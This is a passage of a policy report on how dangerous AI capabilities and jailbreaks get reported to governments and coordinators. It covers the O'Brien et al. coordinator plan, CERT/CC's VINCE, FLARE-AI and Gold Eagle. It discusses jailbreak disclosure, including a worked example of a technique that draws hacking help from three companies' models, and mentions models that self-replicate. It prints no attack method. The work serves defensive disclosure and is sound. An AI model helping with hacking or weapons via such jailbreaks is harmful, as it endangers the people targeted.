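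All reports would go to one office, the coordinator. Researchers would not need to know which agency deals with, say, a model that can copy itself to other computers, and companies would not need to build a relationship with each agency. FAS wanted to put the office in BIS, which already received reports. The longer plan left the choice open and listed three alternatives. The US AI Safety Institute had technical expertise and might worry companies less because its parent body is not a regulator. CISA had experience sharing information about cyber threats, and the Department of Energy had laboratories where it could test models against classified information.

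O'Brien and colleagues estimated that the coordinator would need 15 staff and $8 million a year to process 100 to 1,000 reports. They expected most of these to come from five to ten companies that tested their models about once a quarter. Ten companies testing for six kinds of threat every quarter would produce 240 reports a year, well below the upper estimate, which leaves room for many more from whistleblowers and independent researchers. The budget covers only the coordinator, so the agencies that had to investigate the reports would need separate funding.

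### How a report would reach the right agency

The coordinator's staff would check that each report was in the right category and decide how urgent it was. To keep these decisions consistent, O'Brien and colleagues wanted companies and agencies to agree on a standard like the one CISA uses for software flaws, which sorts them by the response they need, from tracking to immediate action. They preferred this to the better-known system that scores flaws out of ten, because that score reflects technical severity and can miss how widespread a flaw is. Officials would still have to agree on what terms such as "high risk" meant. One official might apply the term to a capability that could cause ten deaths, and another only to one that could cause a thousand.

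Many of the experts interviewed had independently complained that existing descriptions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. A company that cannot tell what it must report may stay silent, or it may overwhelm the coordinator by reporting everything to protect itself from liability.

Each report would then go to a standing group of agencies, private companies and outside experts concerned with one type of threat. The plan suggested these groups:

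| Threat | Suggested lead | Some other members |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Department of Homeland Security | Department of Energy, Defense Threat Reduction Agency |
| Biological weapons | Department of Health and Human Services | Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, State Department |
| Cyberattacks | CISA | Energy and Treasury cybersecurity offices |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | National Nuclear Security Administration | Departments of State and Homeland Security |
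| Deception and political manipulation | CISA | FBI, Federal Election Commission |
| Models that act on their own | A team within the coordinator | Treasury offices for cybersecurity and terrorist finance |

The coordinator would itself keep the group for models that act on their own, because no other part of government was an obvious place for it. Threats that could kill hundreds of people would also go to the President and the National Security Council.

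*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* later suggested a looser arrangement for flaw reports, in which agencies would subscribe to a subject such as cybersecurity and receive every report filed under it. This would save the coordinator from choosing recipients. Members of standing groups, however, know in advance whom they will work with and who is in charge, which matters more when the response involves several agencies.

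Jailbreaks are hard to classify because a researcher may need one to reveal what a model can do, and the report then concerns both a flaw and a capability. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that companies take in both kinds of report through the same form and have their staff separate them afterwards. FAS thought that information about flaws in AI systems needed a separate process, possibly an existing one.

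### Protection for those who report

The proposal lists several reasons why companies and testers may not report dangerous capabilities. A company may fear that an agency will leak its trade secrets, that regulators will punish it, or that it will look reckless. A tester may have signed a non-disclosure agreement. Someone who gets a model to work out nuclear secrets could break the Atomic Energy Act or the Espionage Act, and checking whether a recipe for an illegal drug works could mean making the drug.

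O'Brien and colleagues asked for legal protections against most of these. Trade secrets in a report would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets the public request government records. Employees and contractors could report to the coordinator without fear of retaliation, and its staff would understand AI, unlike those at most government hotlines. For liability, they pointed to the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about cyber threats. FAS added that companies might need similar protection from antitrust law if an independent coordinator passed safety information between competitors.

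Protection from regulators could lead a company that developed a dangerous model carelessly to report the capability partly to shield itself. The plan does not discuss this risk. Congress could limit it by protecting the report itself while leaving agencies free to act on evidence they obtained elsewhere.

If Congress did not require reporting, the coordinator could sign agreements with individual companies. A company would promise to provide complete information, and agencies would promise to keep it secure and use it only for agreed purposes, as far as the law allowed.

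### A biological weapons finding, step by step

The plan's biological example concerns a specialised design tool that academics tested. The same procedure would apply if a contractor tested an unreleased general-purpose model and found that people with no training in biology got much closer to making a dangerous virus with its help than without it.

The contractor would first tell the developer, which could immediately tighten security around the model and postpone its release. The two might disagree about how serious the finding is, since the developer could argue that a patient reader would find the same advice in textbooks. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to settle such disputes. If the developer refused to report, the contractor could go to the coordinator as a whistleblower, but this would be risky until Congress passed the protections.

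If the developer agreed to report, the next delay would depend on its deadline. The plan recommends having one and cites rules that give critical infrastructure operators 72 hours to report a cyber incident, and federal agencies one hour. BIS proposed a much slower schedule that September (Federal Register, 2024). It would have collected reports once a quarter, so a finding from the first week of a quarter could have waited about three months.

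The coordinator would confirm that the finding was biological and send it to the group led by the Department of Health and Human Services. Because a virus could kill hundreds of people, it would also alert the President and the National Security Council. This could happen within a day if the report was clear and the recipients already had the necessary security clearances.

Checking the result would probably take longer. The AI Safety Institute could repeat the test if it had enough biologists and the developer gave it access to the model. The group might need a military laboratory, as in the plan's example, to find out whether the model's instructions worked. It would also want to test comparable models, because the right response depends on whether one company has the problem or several do.

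The group could then start on countermeasures. The developer could block biological requests or restrict them to vetted scientists. Companies that make DNA to order could improve their screening, which in 2024 mostly looked for similarity to known dangerous sequences and could miss a new design. Health agencies could work on vaccines and treatments, and the State Department could warn allies. The developer's restrictions might take days, but better screening would need new methods and the industry's cooperation, and a vaccine could take longer still.

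The plan would not require the developer to wait for the health agencies. FAS stressed that the plan placed no restrictions on how companies conducted their activities. Officials could ask for a delay or look for another law that let them impose one, but the developer might release the model before the agencies were ready.

### What the extra warning buys

A developer can only control its own model. In the plan's biological example, many other groups could, according to forecasts, build a similar tool within six to twelve months, and some might publish it. By then, restricting the first model would do little, but better DNA screening would still work against people using any model or none. This seems to me the best reason to involve defenders. It also makes slow reporting more harmful, since a three-month wait would use up half of a six-month head start.

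In the plan's cyber example, officials use the hacking model to repair critical infrastructure, and an adversary's equivalent model achieves very little a year later. This outcome depends on the owners of power grids and hospitals installing the repairs in time. Expecting them to do so may be optimistic, given how few of the flaws Anthropic reported are known to have been patched by software maintainers.

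O'Brien and colleagues accept that a warning helps only if attackers do not yet know about the capability, or know about it but cannot access a model that has it. Reporting privately can keep attackers unaware for longer. Their access to such a model depends on the developer's security and release decisions, and on how quickly competitors catch up.

### Whether companies would report their worst findings

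Voluntary reporting is likely to work best for findings that a company can disclose with little harm to itself. A company can report that its model is slightly better than its predecessor at writing phishing emails and look responsible for doing so. Companies have the most reason to withhold the worst findings. Reporting that a model can help an amateur make a virus, for example, might delay a valuable product and invite regulation.

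Developers still have reasons to report dangerous capabilities. Governments hold classified knowledge about weapons, and a worried developer may want their help in judging what it has found. It may also expect an employee to reveal the finding sooner or later. But these reasons matter most to companies that already take the danger seriously.

A legal duty to report would reach companies that would not report voluntarily, but it would cover only the tests they had run. A company that had to report every bad result might decide to test less, or less thoroughly. O'Brien and colleagues also wanted Congress to pay for government testing, partly so that officials would not have to rely on what companies told them. Without government testing, a mandatory system could miss the most dangerous model even if companies filed every required report.

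Several of the experts interviewed worried that a system built to detect sudden jumps would miss a model that became slightly more dangerous with each version. FAS still recommended starting with a small "fire alarm" system because it saw no immediate concern in the models of 2024. It recommended moving to continuous monitoring if the evidence changed.

### When there is no countermeasure

For some capabilities, defenders may have nothing useful to do. Under the plan, governments could then try to stop the capability from being developed or spreading, for example through export controls or tighter security at AI companies. The coordinator would not have these powers itself, and no government could use them to recall an open-weight model.

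Telling a dozen agencies about such a capability might do more harm than good, since any of them could leak the information and few could help. It would make more sense to tell only the agencies that can restrict access, and to bring in others when there is something for them to do.

It is also hard to say when the secrecy should end, and the plan sets no date for publishing a dangerous capability. Agencies could keep a finding secret for years, and the public would have no way to judge whether they had acted on it. In 2023, the UK Government had suggested a compromise: publish summaries of test results but not the techniques that brought out the capability. Thieves could still learn from a summary which model to steal, so the developer would need to secure the model before the summary was published.

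### Keeping a report secret

The coordinator would collect only the information it needed, mark how sensitive each report was, and withhold some details from other agencies. But the suggested biological group is large, with 15 participants. Twelve are bodies named for that group, including its lead, and the other three (the AI Safety Institute, the White House science office and staff from the National Science Foundation) would join every group. O'Brien and colleagues saw the coordinator's ability to send a report to a whole group at once as an advantage.

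As an illustration, if each recipient had a 2 per cent chance of leaking a report within a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 8 per cent with four recipients and about 26 per cent with 15. The coordinator could reduce the risk by sending the full report only to the few people who had to verify it and a short warning to the rest. DNA companies, for instance, may need to know what to screen for but not which model prompted the request.

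Some companies would also worry about how the government might use a report on a model's hacking abilities. The plan suggests that the US government credibly signal to other countries that it does not intend to weaponise reported capabilities, but it proposes no law to prevent it from doing so.

### After the executive order

BIS sent companies a compulsory survey under Executive Order 14110 on 26 January 2024, and a rule it proposed that September would have required similar reports every quarter. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), the rule covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second. At full capacity, a cluster of that size could perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days.

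The rule would have given officials some of the information that O'Brien and colleagues wanted them to have, including the results of tests on biological weapons, software exploits and self-replication. It would not have created the coordinator or working groups they proposed. In the Federal Register, BIS justified the reports mainly by the needs of the defence industry, as the Defense Production Act required, and promised to keep the reports confidential.

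President Trump rescinded the executive order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. This removed the instruction behind the proposed rule, and a company that made the biological finding described above no longer had a duty under the order to tell the government. FAS had warned that a new administration might rescind the order, which was one reason to ask Congress for a law.

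Some later policies resemble parts of the plan, although this does not show that officials borrowed from it. A Biden-era export rule on chips and model weights also used computing power as a proxy for danger, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains. Gold Eagle is also a government clearinghouse, but for software flaws. Laws in the European Union and California require large developers to report serious incidents, though the plan was meant to provide earlier warning.

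## CERT/CC and FLARE-AI: sending AI flaws to a publicly funded coordinator

O'Brien and colleagues wanted a new government office to act as coordinator for dangerous capabilities. The United States has long had a publicly funded coordinator for software flaws, CERT/CC. In 2026, researchers linked CERT/CC to FLARE-AI, an online form for reporting flaws in AI systems.

CERT/CC, which Carnegie Mellon University describes as the world's first computer security incident response team, is part of the university's Software Engineering Institute. According to *Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022), which presents a protocol for cases that involve many suppliers, the Department of Defense sponsors the institute and the Department of Homeland Security funded the work on the protocol. Someone who reports a flaw to CERT/CC therefore deals with university staff, but the government pays for much of their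 work.

The centre was thinking about AI before chatbots became popular. Spring and Householder (2021) used a thought experiment to examine what would change if flaws in machine-learning systems received CVE numbers. They followed such a flaw from discovery to response and saw no clear line of communication between the academics who studied weaknesses in learning algorithms and the people who ran systems built on them. In the summer of 2023 the institute concluded that AI needed its own response team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. That team, AISIRT, now helps CERT/CC assess reports about AI.

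CVE numbers for AI models are still rare. Longpre and colleagues count only two related to machine learning. They presumably mean flaws in models themselves, since bugs in machine-learning software often receive them.

### How CERT/CC handles a case

CERT/CC coordinates only some of the flaws that people report to it. It considers whether the supplier has stopped replying, typically for about two weeks, and whether the flaw affects several suppliers or could cause nationwide damage. It may also step in if the reporter wants to stay anonymous or if the reporter and supplier need a mediator. Barton-Cooper's report to xAI received only an automated reply, so it would have met the first condition within weeks.

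CERT/CC handles cases on VINCE (Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment), a web platform it built in 2020. CERT/CC's *Case Handling* explains the procedure. The reporter fills in a form and receives a tracking number by email. While the report is pending, the coordinators can ask questions and the reporter can add files. If the coordinators accept the report, they open a case and add the suppliers they believe are affected, each of which gets an email. A company that hears of the case some other way can ask to join.

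Everyone in the case shares a discussion page, where the coordinators pin the main facts at the top and participants post messages and documents below. A private inbox reaches only the coordinators, so a supplier cannot use it to contact the reporter or a competitor. Each supplier then lists its product's status as affected, unaffected or unknown, and may add a statement. The coordinators approve these entries, usually show everyone in the case a draft of the public notice, and publish it as a "vulnerability note".

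The shared page saves the coordinators from relaying every question and lets engineers at one company learn from how another tried to fix the flaw. It also means more people know about the flaw. CERT/CC's *Reporter FAQ* warns that anyone added to a case, including every supplier, can see the original report, so a reporter should leave out anything that only one company needs, such as the full instructions a model gave for making a weapon.

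A reporter who wants to stay anonymous can open an account under an invented name, with an email address that does not identify them, and still join the discussion. This is better than an anonymous letter because the engineers can ask the reporter how to reproduce the flaw.

### CISA's move to its own platform

CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, used VINCE from 2020 for cases it coordinated itself. On 17 September 2026 it moved to a new version, VINCE-NT. *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (Poireault, 2026) reports that CISA's own disclosure team now owns, sponsors and manages the platform. CISA promised better triage tools, more automatic publication of advisories, stronger support for cases with many parties and better statistics on how its cases progress. It planned to move active cases over several weeks and leave inactive ones on VINCE.

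The statistics could be the most useful of these for judging the channel. If CISA published the time from report to notification and from notification to repair, outsiders could see which stage takes longer.

The move also means that people reporting flaws to CISA now send them to a platform managed by the government, where previously they used one hosted by a university. This will matter little for most software bugs, but a researcher with a working jailbreak that gets weapons advice from a model may care more, and can still go to CERT/CC.

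As of September 2025, CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* lists AI among the technologies it covers. The law behind the programme defines a security vulnerability as any attribute of hardware, software, process or procedure that could help defeat a security control. A jailbreak fits this definition fairly well if a model's safeguards count as a security control. But CISA's authority concerns flaws relating to critical infrastructure, such as power and water. A jailbreak that helps someone attack a power station might qualify, but one that produces a recipe for poison seems less likely to.

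CISA collects reports, analyses them with the supplier, coordinates a repair, gives users time to install it, and then publishes the flaw. If the supplier does not respond or will not agree to a reasonable timetable, CISA may publish as early as 45 days after first trying to contact it, even if no patch exists.

CISA also addresses the fear that a government will keep a flaw for its own use. US agencies use a joint procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret so that they can exploit it. Flaws that reach CISA through its disclosure programme are exempt, so agencies cannot use the process to withhold them from the supplier. This protection is limited because the exemption comes from the charter of the process, which an administration could rewrite without Congress, and because it does not by itself prevent an official who has seen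 a report from passing it on.

AI companies have another route to CISA. In January 2025, CISA published a playbook for sharing information about threats to AI systems, with one checklist for attacks in progress and another for new vulnerabilities. Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the contributors, according to Axios' *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats*. Much of the playbook came out of two exercises in 2024, one of which simulated an AI security incident aimed at the financial sector.

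The playbook is for companies' technical staff and does little for an outside researcher who cannot get a reply. It could help at the next stage, when a company that knows about an attack warns others. Participation is voluntary, and people who worked on the playbook told Axios that they had needed three and a half years to build enough trust to share confidential information. CISA's director left within days of its publication, and Republican leaders in the Senate had called for abolishing the agency. Scale AI, which hosted one of the exercises, said it would keep sharing information even if the programme ended. Trust between particular people is hard to pass on to their successors, which is a weakness in any channel not backed by a legal duty.

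### Whether a coordinator speeds up repair

Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) provide some of the best evidence on this question in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that kept a database of security flaws. They estimated that public disclosure made a supplier that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment.

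If a supplier has a 1 per cent chance of releasing a patch each day while a flaw is private, half of all such flaws would have a patch after about 69 days. If disclosure raises the daily chance to 2.5 per cent, half would have one after about 27 days. The daily rates are illustrative, and only their ratio comes from the study.

This result concerns publication, however, and a coordinator keeps the flaw private at first. The result suggests that suppliers move faster once the public knows about a flaw, so a coordinator can probably hurry them only if they believe it will publish on time. The study is therefore better evidence for firm deadlines than for confidential reporting itself.

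Arora and colleagues also found that suppliers responded faster to flaws that CERT/CC had disclosed. Disclosure may have sped up their response, since many of their customers read CERT/CC's notices. But CERT/CC chooses its cases, and it may have chosen flaws that suppliers would have fixed quickly anyway. The study considered severity scores, but these can leave out some of what makes a flaw urgent, such as how many suppliers share it.

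A blogger later reanalysed data from 2001 to 2003 that the four researchers had released. In the raw figures, public flaws took longer to patch than private ones. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) suggests this is because people report the most dangerous flaws privately and suppliers fix those first. After adjusting for severity and a few other factors, the blogger estimated that patches for private flaws took 35 per cent longer on average. The gap was about 90 per cent for minor flaws and 13 per cent for severe ones.

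These percentages deserve little weight. The blogger called the model's quality very poor, and a revised version raised the average to 63 per cent. The reported direction of the effect also seems wrong. In this type of model a positive coefficient means that patches arrive sooner, and the coefficient for private disclosure is positive on average, so either the variable is mislabelled or the blogger read the result backwards. The reanalysis is still a useful warning that private and public flaws differ in ways that make a simple comparison misleading.

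Publishing a flaw is also different from publishing a working attack. According to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute studied 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. They found that releasing attack code before a patch existed gave criminals a head start and did not make companies treat the problem as urgent.

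It is hard to say how much of this applies to AI models. The data behind the main study are more than 20 years old and come from a time when customers installed most software themselves. Some differences favour AI. Arora and colleagues measured when suppliers released patches, not when customers installed them. A developer that repairs a hosted model protects all its users at once.

Other differences make the threat of publication less suitable for AI flaws than for software flaws. A software supplier hurries to fix a disclosed flaw partly because its own customers are in danger and will complain, whereas the victims of a jailbreak may have no connection with the developer. A description of a jailbreak is also often enough to use it, while a software flaw can be described without giving readers the means to attack it. A coordinator that publishes an unfixed jailbreak to punish a slow company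 may therefore mostly harm other people.

### The call for an AI disclosure centre

By the end of 2024, some researchers doubted that existing arrangements could handle AI flaws. *Mind the Gap* (2024) proposed an independent third party to oversee the reporting of AI security incidents and give guidance. It listed problems the body would have to solve, including how to protect intellectual property in data and models, how to make the right organisation take responsibility for a flaw, and how much information others need in order to learn from it.

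*In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper by Longpre and 33 co-authors, made a more detailed proposal. According to Stanford CRFM's summary, researchers would send a standard report to an AI Disclosure Coordination Center. The centre would pass the report to government agencies and to everyone who could help fix the flaw, from training data suppliers to app makers. For sensitive flaws, it would set the length of the embargo and handle requests to extend it.

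CERT/CC does much of this already. The hard part for AI would be finding out whom to notify, since companies often build a model into a product without saying so. The model's developer knows its paying customers, so the coordinator would depend on the developer to pass on the warning, but nobody has a complete list of who uses an open-weight model.

The standard report would also say how often a flaw appears, which Stanford CRFM recommends for reports about a model's output. A faulty login check fails the same way every time, but a jailbreak may work on one attempt in three. Without that figure, a company that tries a jailbreak twice and sees two refusals might close the case.

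### How FLARE-AI works

FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues presented in 2026, provides a standard report and a way to send it, and leaves coordination to bodies such as CERT/CC. The team began by surveying 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and databases of AI incidents. Nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations in some way, but the team found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors.

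The forms in this selection from the survey differ greatly in length. A long form gives the recipient more information but may discourage people from reporting.

| Form | Covers | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (security flaws) | OpenAI's systems | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic | Anthropic's systems | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google | Google's systems | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
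| CERT/CC | Any system | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any system | 15 | 53 | No |
| CISA (security incidents) | Any system | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| FLARE-AI | Any system | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

The non-profit MITRE maintains MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The entry for CISA concerns a form for incidents, but CISA explained that its separate programme for vulnerabilities did accept anonymous reports.

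A form with more fields can still omit the ones that developers and coordinators need. Developers told the team that they need to know the exact version of a model, whether the reporter used it through a website, an app or another company's product, and where the reporter was, since local laws differ. Most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box. Coordinators want to know whether the reporter has already published the flaw or is about to, but only CERT/CC and Google ask this on their forms.

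Between June and August 2025, the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Nine worked for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and others came from CERT/CC, CISA, MITRE and companies that run bug bounties. Reporters wanted a short form, while recipients wanted enough detail to reproduce the flaw.

FLARE-AI tries to satisfy both by asking three yes-or-no questions first:

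- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve sexual abuse material showing children, whether real or synthetic?

The first two answers determine which further questions the reporter sees. Someone reporting a chatbot that gives bad medical advice by accident, for example, can skip the questions about attackers. The third question protects both the reporter and the recipients, since possessing or sending such material can be a crime even in order to report it. If the answer is yes, FLARE-AI stops the normal submission and shows the reporter which authorities to contact. Of the 12 systems in the survey, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this.

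The reporter then completes six required fields and any optional ones they choose. FLARE-AI turns the answers into a machine-readable file, so a recipient can load details such as the model's name or the type of flaw into its own system without retyping them. The reporter can just download the file. They can also select recipients from dozens of developers, security agencies, coordinators and databases, and FLARE-AI sends the report to each through a direct connection or an official email address.

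FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, so a single break-in should not expose them all, whereas one at the clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed could. But each recipient keeps its own copy, so a report sent to ten organisations could leak from any of them. FLARE-AI also cannot follow up with a company that fails to reply, so the reporter or a coordinator such as CERT/CC has to do that.

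FLARE-AI's ease of use could also create work for its recipients. If ten organisations each spend an hour checking a mistaken report, one submission wastes ten hours. AI models can now write plausible reports in large numbers. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that people could abuse the sending function if it lacks proper access controls, and that large organisations may find it easier than small ones to adapt their systems to the new format.

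So far, the evidence for FLARE-AI is mostly about the form itself. Security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had previously found, and the team corrected confusing terms and added "unknown" as an answer where people needed it. Longpre and colleagues left the question of whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports, faster triage or better coordination to future research. Several organisations have committed to receiving reports through it, but that does not commit them to fixing the flaws. Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at the Software Engineering Institute and advised the project, thinks many AI flaws have likely gone unreported. If so, an easier form should get some of them reported, but it would not help a researcher whose report a company has already received and ignored.

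### One jailbreak, three companies

A researcher might discover a technique that gets detailed help with hacking from models made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Without a coordinator, they would have to find three reporting routes and explain the technique three times. If they belong to one company's private bounty programme, its confidentiality terms may also forbid them from telling the other two.

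On FLARE-AI, the researcher answers that the flaw has caused no known harm, that someone with bad intentions could use it, and that it does not involve sexual abuse material. They name the three models, describe the technique and say how often it worked on each. This could take an hour or less if they have good notes.

FLARE-AI uses the models' names to suggest recipients, including developers, coordinators and incident databases. Incident databases help people learn from past failures, but many publish what they receive. If a jailbreak still works, the researcher should send the report only to the three companies and a coordinator until the companies have fixed it.

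The copy for CERT/CC goes into VINCE. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that staff from CERT/CC and AISIRT review such reports and, if they think it is warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also look for other products with the same weakness, which a single reporter rarely has the time or access for. Here they might find that a coding tool built on one of the models is also affected, and add its maker to the case.

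FLARE-AI sends the report directly to the companies, so they could have it within minutes, and CERT/CC does little to speed up the first warning. CERT/CC is more useful if a company does not respond, if the companies disagree about the severity, or if the researcher has missed someone who needs the report.

Timing the repairs is easier than for ordinary software, where attackers can study the first supplier's patch and use what they learn against other suppliers' customers. A developer that adds a filter to a hosted model releases no patch. Each company can repair its model as soon as it is ready, but publication of the technique has to wait for the slowest company.

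VINCE's categories fit the result poorly. Suppose the technique worked on 40 per cent of attempts at first and works on 3 per cent after the company adds a filter. Someone who tried 50 times would still have about a 78 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent, yet the company might want to call its model "unaffected". Its statement would need to give the new success rate, and ideally AISIRT would check that rate with variations on the original prompt.

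McIlvenny says CERT/CC can issue CVE numbers and public notes for flaws reported this way. A CVE number would leave a lasting record that the company knew about the jailbreak. It would be less useful than usual for checking whether a product is safe, because customers of a hosted model often cannot see which version they are using.

Suppose two companies repair their models and the third never answers. CERT/CC says it will encourage a silent supplier to respond but will plan to publish. Publishing an ordinary software flaw at least lets customers switch the product off or protect it in some other way. But this jailbreak endangers the targets of the hacking, and most of them have no say in whether the third company's model stays online.

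CERT/CC could publish a note that names the company but leaves out the jailbreak technique. This would put some pressure on the company without helping attackers much, although the company could reply that nobody can check such a vague accusation. CERT/CC could answer by having another laboratory confirm the jailbreak privately. If the company still did nothing, the researcher would need to find a regulator with the power to order a repair.

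This route suits some reports much better than others. An AI-discovered vulnerability in a web browser fits VINCE without changes. FLARE-AI's broad definition of a hazard may also let someone report a dangerous capability, such as a model's skill at designing viruses. But anyone reporting that through VINCE would be asked which suppliers are affected, and the people who most need the warning are health officials and the companies that make DNA. Carnegie Mellon University sees FLARE-AI and CERT/CC as possible parts of a chain that would include a federal clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity. That would extend their reach within software security but would not bring in health officials or DNA companies.

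## Gold Eagle: the US clearinghouse for flaws found by AI

President Trump ordered the creation of a federal clearinghouse for software flaws on 2 June 2026, in Executive Order 14409. Section 2(d), in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury 30 days to form it. The clearinghouse was to find and validate flaws, rank repairs by urgency and help distribute patches. It was also to coordinate scanning for "software vulnerabilities" so that organisations did not all search the same code. The Treasury leads it in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. AI companies and critical infrastructure operators take part voluntarily.

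The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. Officials promised patching "at a speed and scale never seen before" and said that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank flaws, but gave no figures. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the announcement did not name the companies taking part or explain how officials would choose software to test. The announcement also gave no limit on how long findings would stay confidential and did not specify whether participants had to write or install patches.

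Funding was another gap, as the order relies on existing budgets. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse for the 2027 financial year.

### Software flaws, not jailbreaks

Gold Eagle is for vulnerabilities discovered by AI and probably not for jailbreaks. Section 2(d) mentions only software vulnerabilities and their patches, while a jailbreak exploits a model's learned behaviour. When CISA describes Gold Eagle, it uses the phrase "AI-enabled vulnerability reporting" to mean reports produced with the help of AI, not reports about AI.

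The Congressional Research Service described the clearinghouse as a place to centralise information on "AI-related vulnerabilities and threats". Jailbreaks might fit that description, but it predates the launch and goes beyond the order's text. The order does not expressly exclude jailbreaks, so officials could decide to accept them later. They would then need different specialists from those who check software patches, because someone would have to judge whether a model's answer would help a person build a weapon.

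An ordinary bug in an AI company's product, such as a faulty login check, is a software vulnerability and should fall within Gold Eagle's scope. Carnegie Mellon University presents FLARE-AI as the formal route for reporting flaws in a model itself to developers and suppliers.

Section 3 of the order deals separately with dangerous capabilities, but only those related to hacking. The NSA's director uses classified tests to decide which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. O'Brien and colleagues had wanted a single office to receive reports of every kind of dangerous capability. Under Trump's order, neither the clearinghouse nor the tests would cover a company's discovery that its model could help an amateur make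 a biological virus.

### How a report should become a patch

Officials and journalists gave conflicting accounts of where reports go. At the launch, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute had helped build the "intake portion" of the clearinghouse, and described a second system for coordination. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* calls the second system VINTS but gives the full name of VINCE, Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive reported that VINCE would take in the reports.

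CISA's statement of 14 August clears up most of this. According to Jamison's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), Gold Eagle receives reports, validates them and removes duplicates, and the reports that meet CISA's requirements for coordinated disclosure then become cases in VINCE. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) had described the same two platforms in July. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, quotes CISA's advice to "continue to use VINCE" for traditional disclosure. So a researcher who found one flaw by hand would go straight to VINCE, while a company whose model found hundreds would go to Gold Eagle first.

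CISA changed the second platform in September, when it moved its own cases to VINCE-NT. A notice on the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* says that after 17 November 2026 all vulnerability reports to CISA must go through VINCE-NT, where the agency will manage all its disclosure cases. Gold Eagle's cases should therefore end up there too. It is less clear whether a company with hundreds of AI-found flaws should still send them to Gold Eagle first, because the notice makes no exception for Gold Eagle.

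The move also weakens one argument for trusting the system. K&L Gates had pointed out that the Software Engineering Institute is a federally funded research centre, which must avoid conflicts of interest and generally may not compete with private industry. The firm thought the government had deliberately chosen the institute as a custodian for companies' secrets. Two months later, CISA was hosting its cases itself. CISA advertised the new platform as safer, but *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (French, 2026) reports that the agency did not answer questions about the security improvements before publication.

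Six banks might use the same AI model to check an open-source library that handles their payments, and all find the same flaw, which lets an attacker run code. Without a clearinghouse, the library's maintainers could receive six reports in six formats. If each report takes an hour to check, they would spend five hours on duplicates.

With Gold Eagle, the banks could have divided up the scanning beforehand. If they had not, the clearinghouse would have merged the six reports into one and confirmed that the flaw was real. Merging requires care because two flaws can cause the same crash, and treating them as one would leave a flaw unrepaired. CISA and CERT/CC rank flaws by how urgently they need a response, and a flaw in software that handles payments at six banks would probably rank high. The maintainers would then have received one tested report through the disclosure platform.

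A senior official told The Record that a team of government and industry engineers would also help fix flaws. Once a patch existed, Gold Eagle would send federal agencies and infrastructure operators the patch, or advice on what to do until they could install it. At launch, its administrators were still building a way to distribute this information without leaking it.

Everyone in this chain can decline to act. SC Media describes Gold Eagle as a way to coordinate repairs, with no power to order companies to make them. If the library's only maintainer is a volunteer who is busy that month, the banks have to wait or write the patch themselves.

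### More flaws than people can fix

Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck searched Anthropic's public ledger and found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Anthropic's own count of patched flaws is higher, at 629, perhaps because a flaw counts as fixed at a different stage in each. By either count, maintainers had fixed fewer than one in eight of the roughly 5,000 flaws that Anthropic had reported.

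The gap does not show that maintainers ignored those reports, some of which were recent. Many open-source projects were already struggling with the surge in AI-found bugs when Gold Eagle opened, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*. A model can search one project after another, but each project still has the same few people to write and test the fixes.

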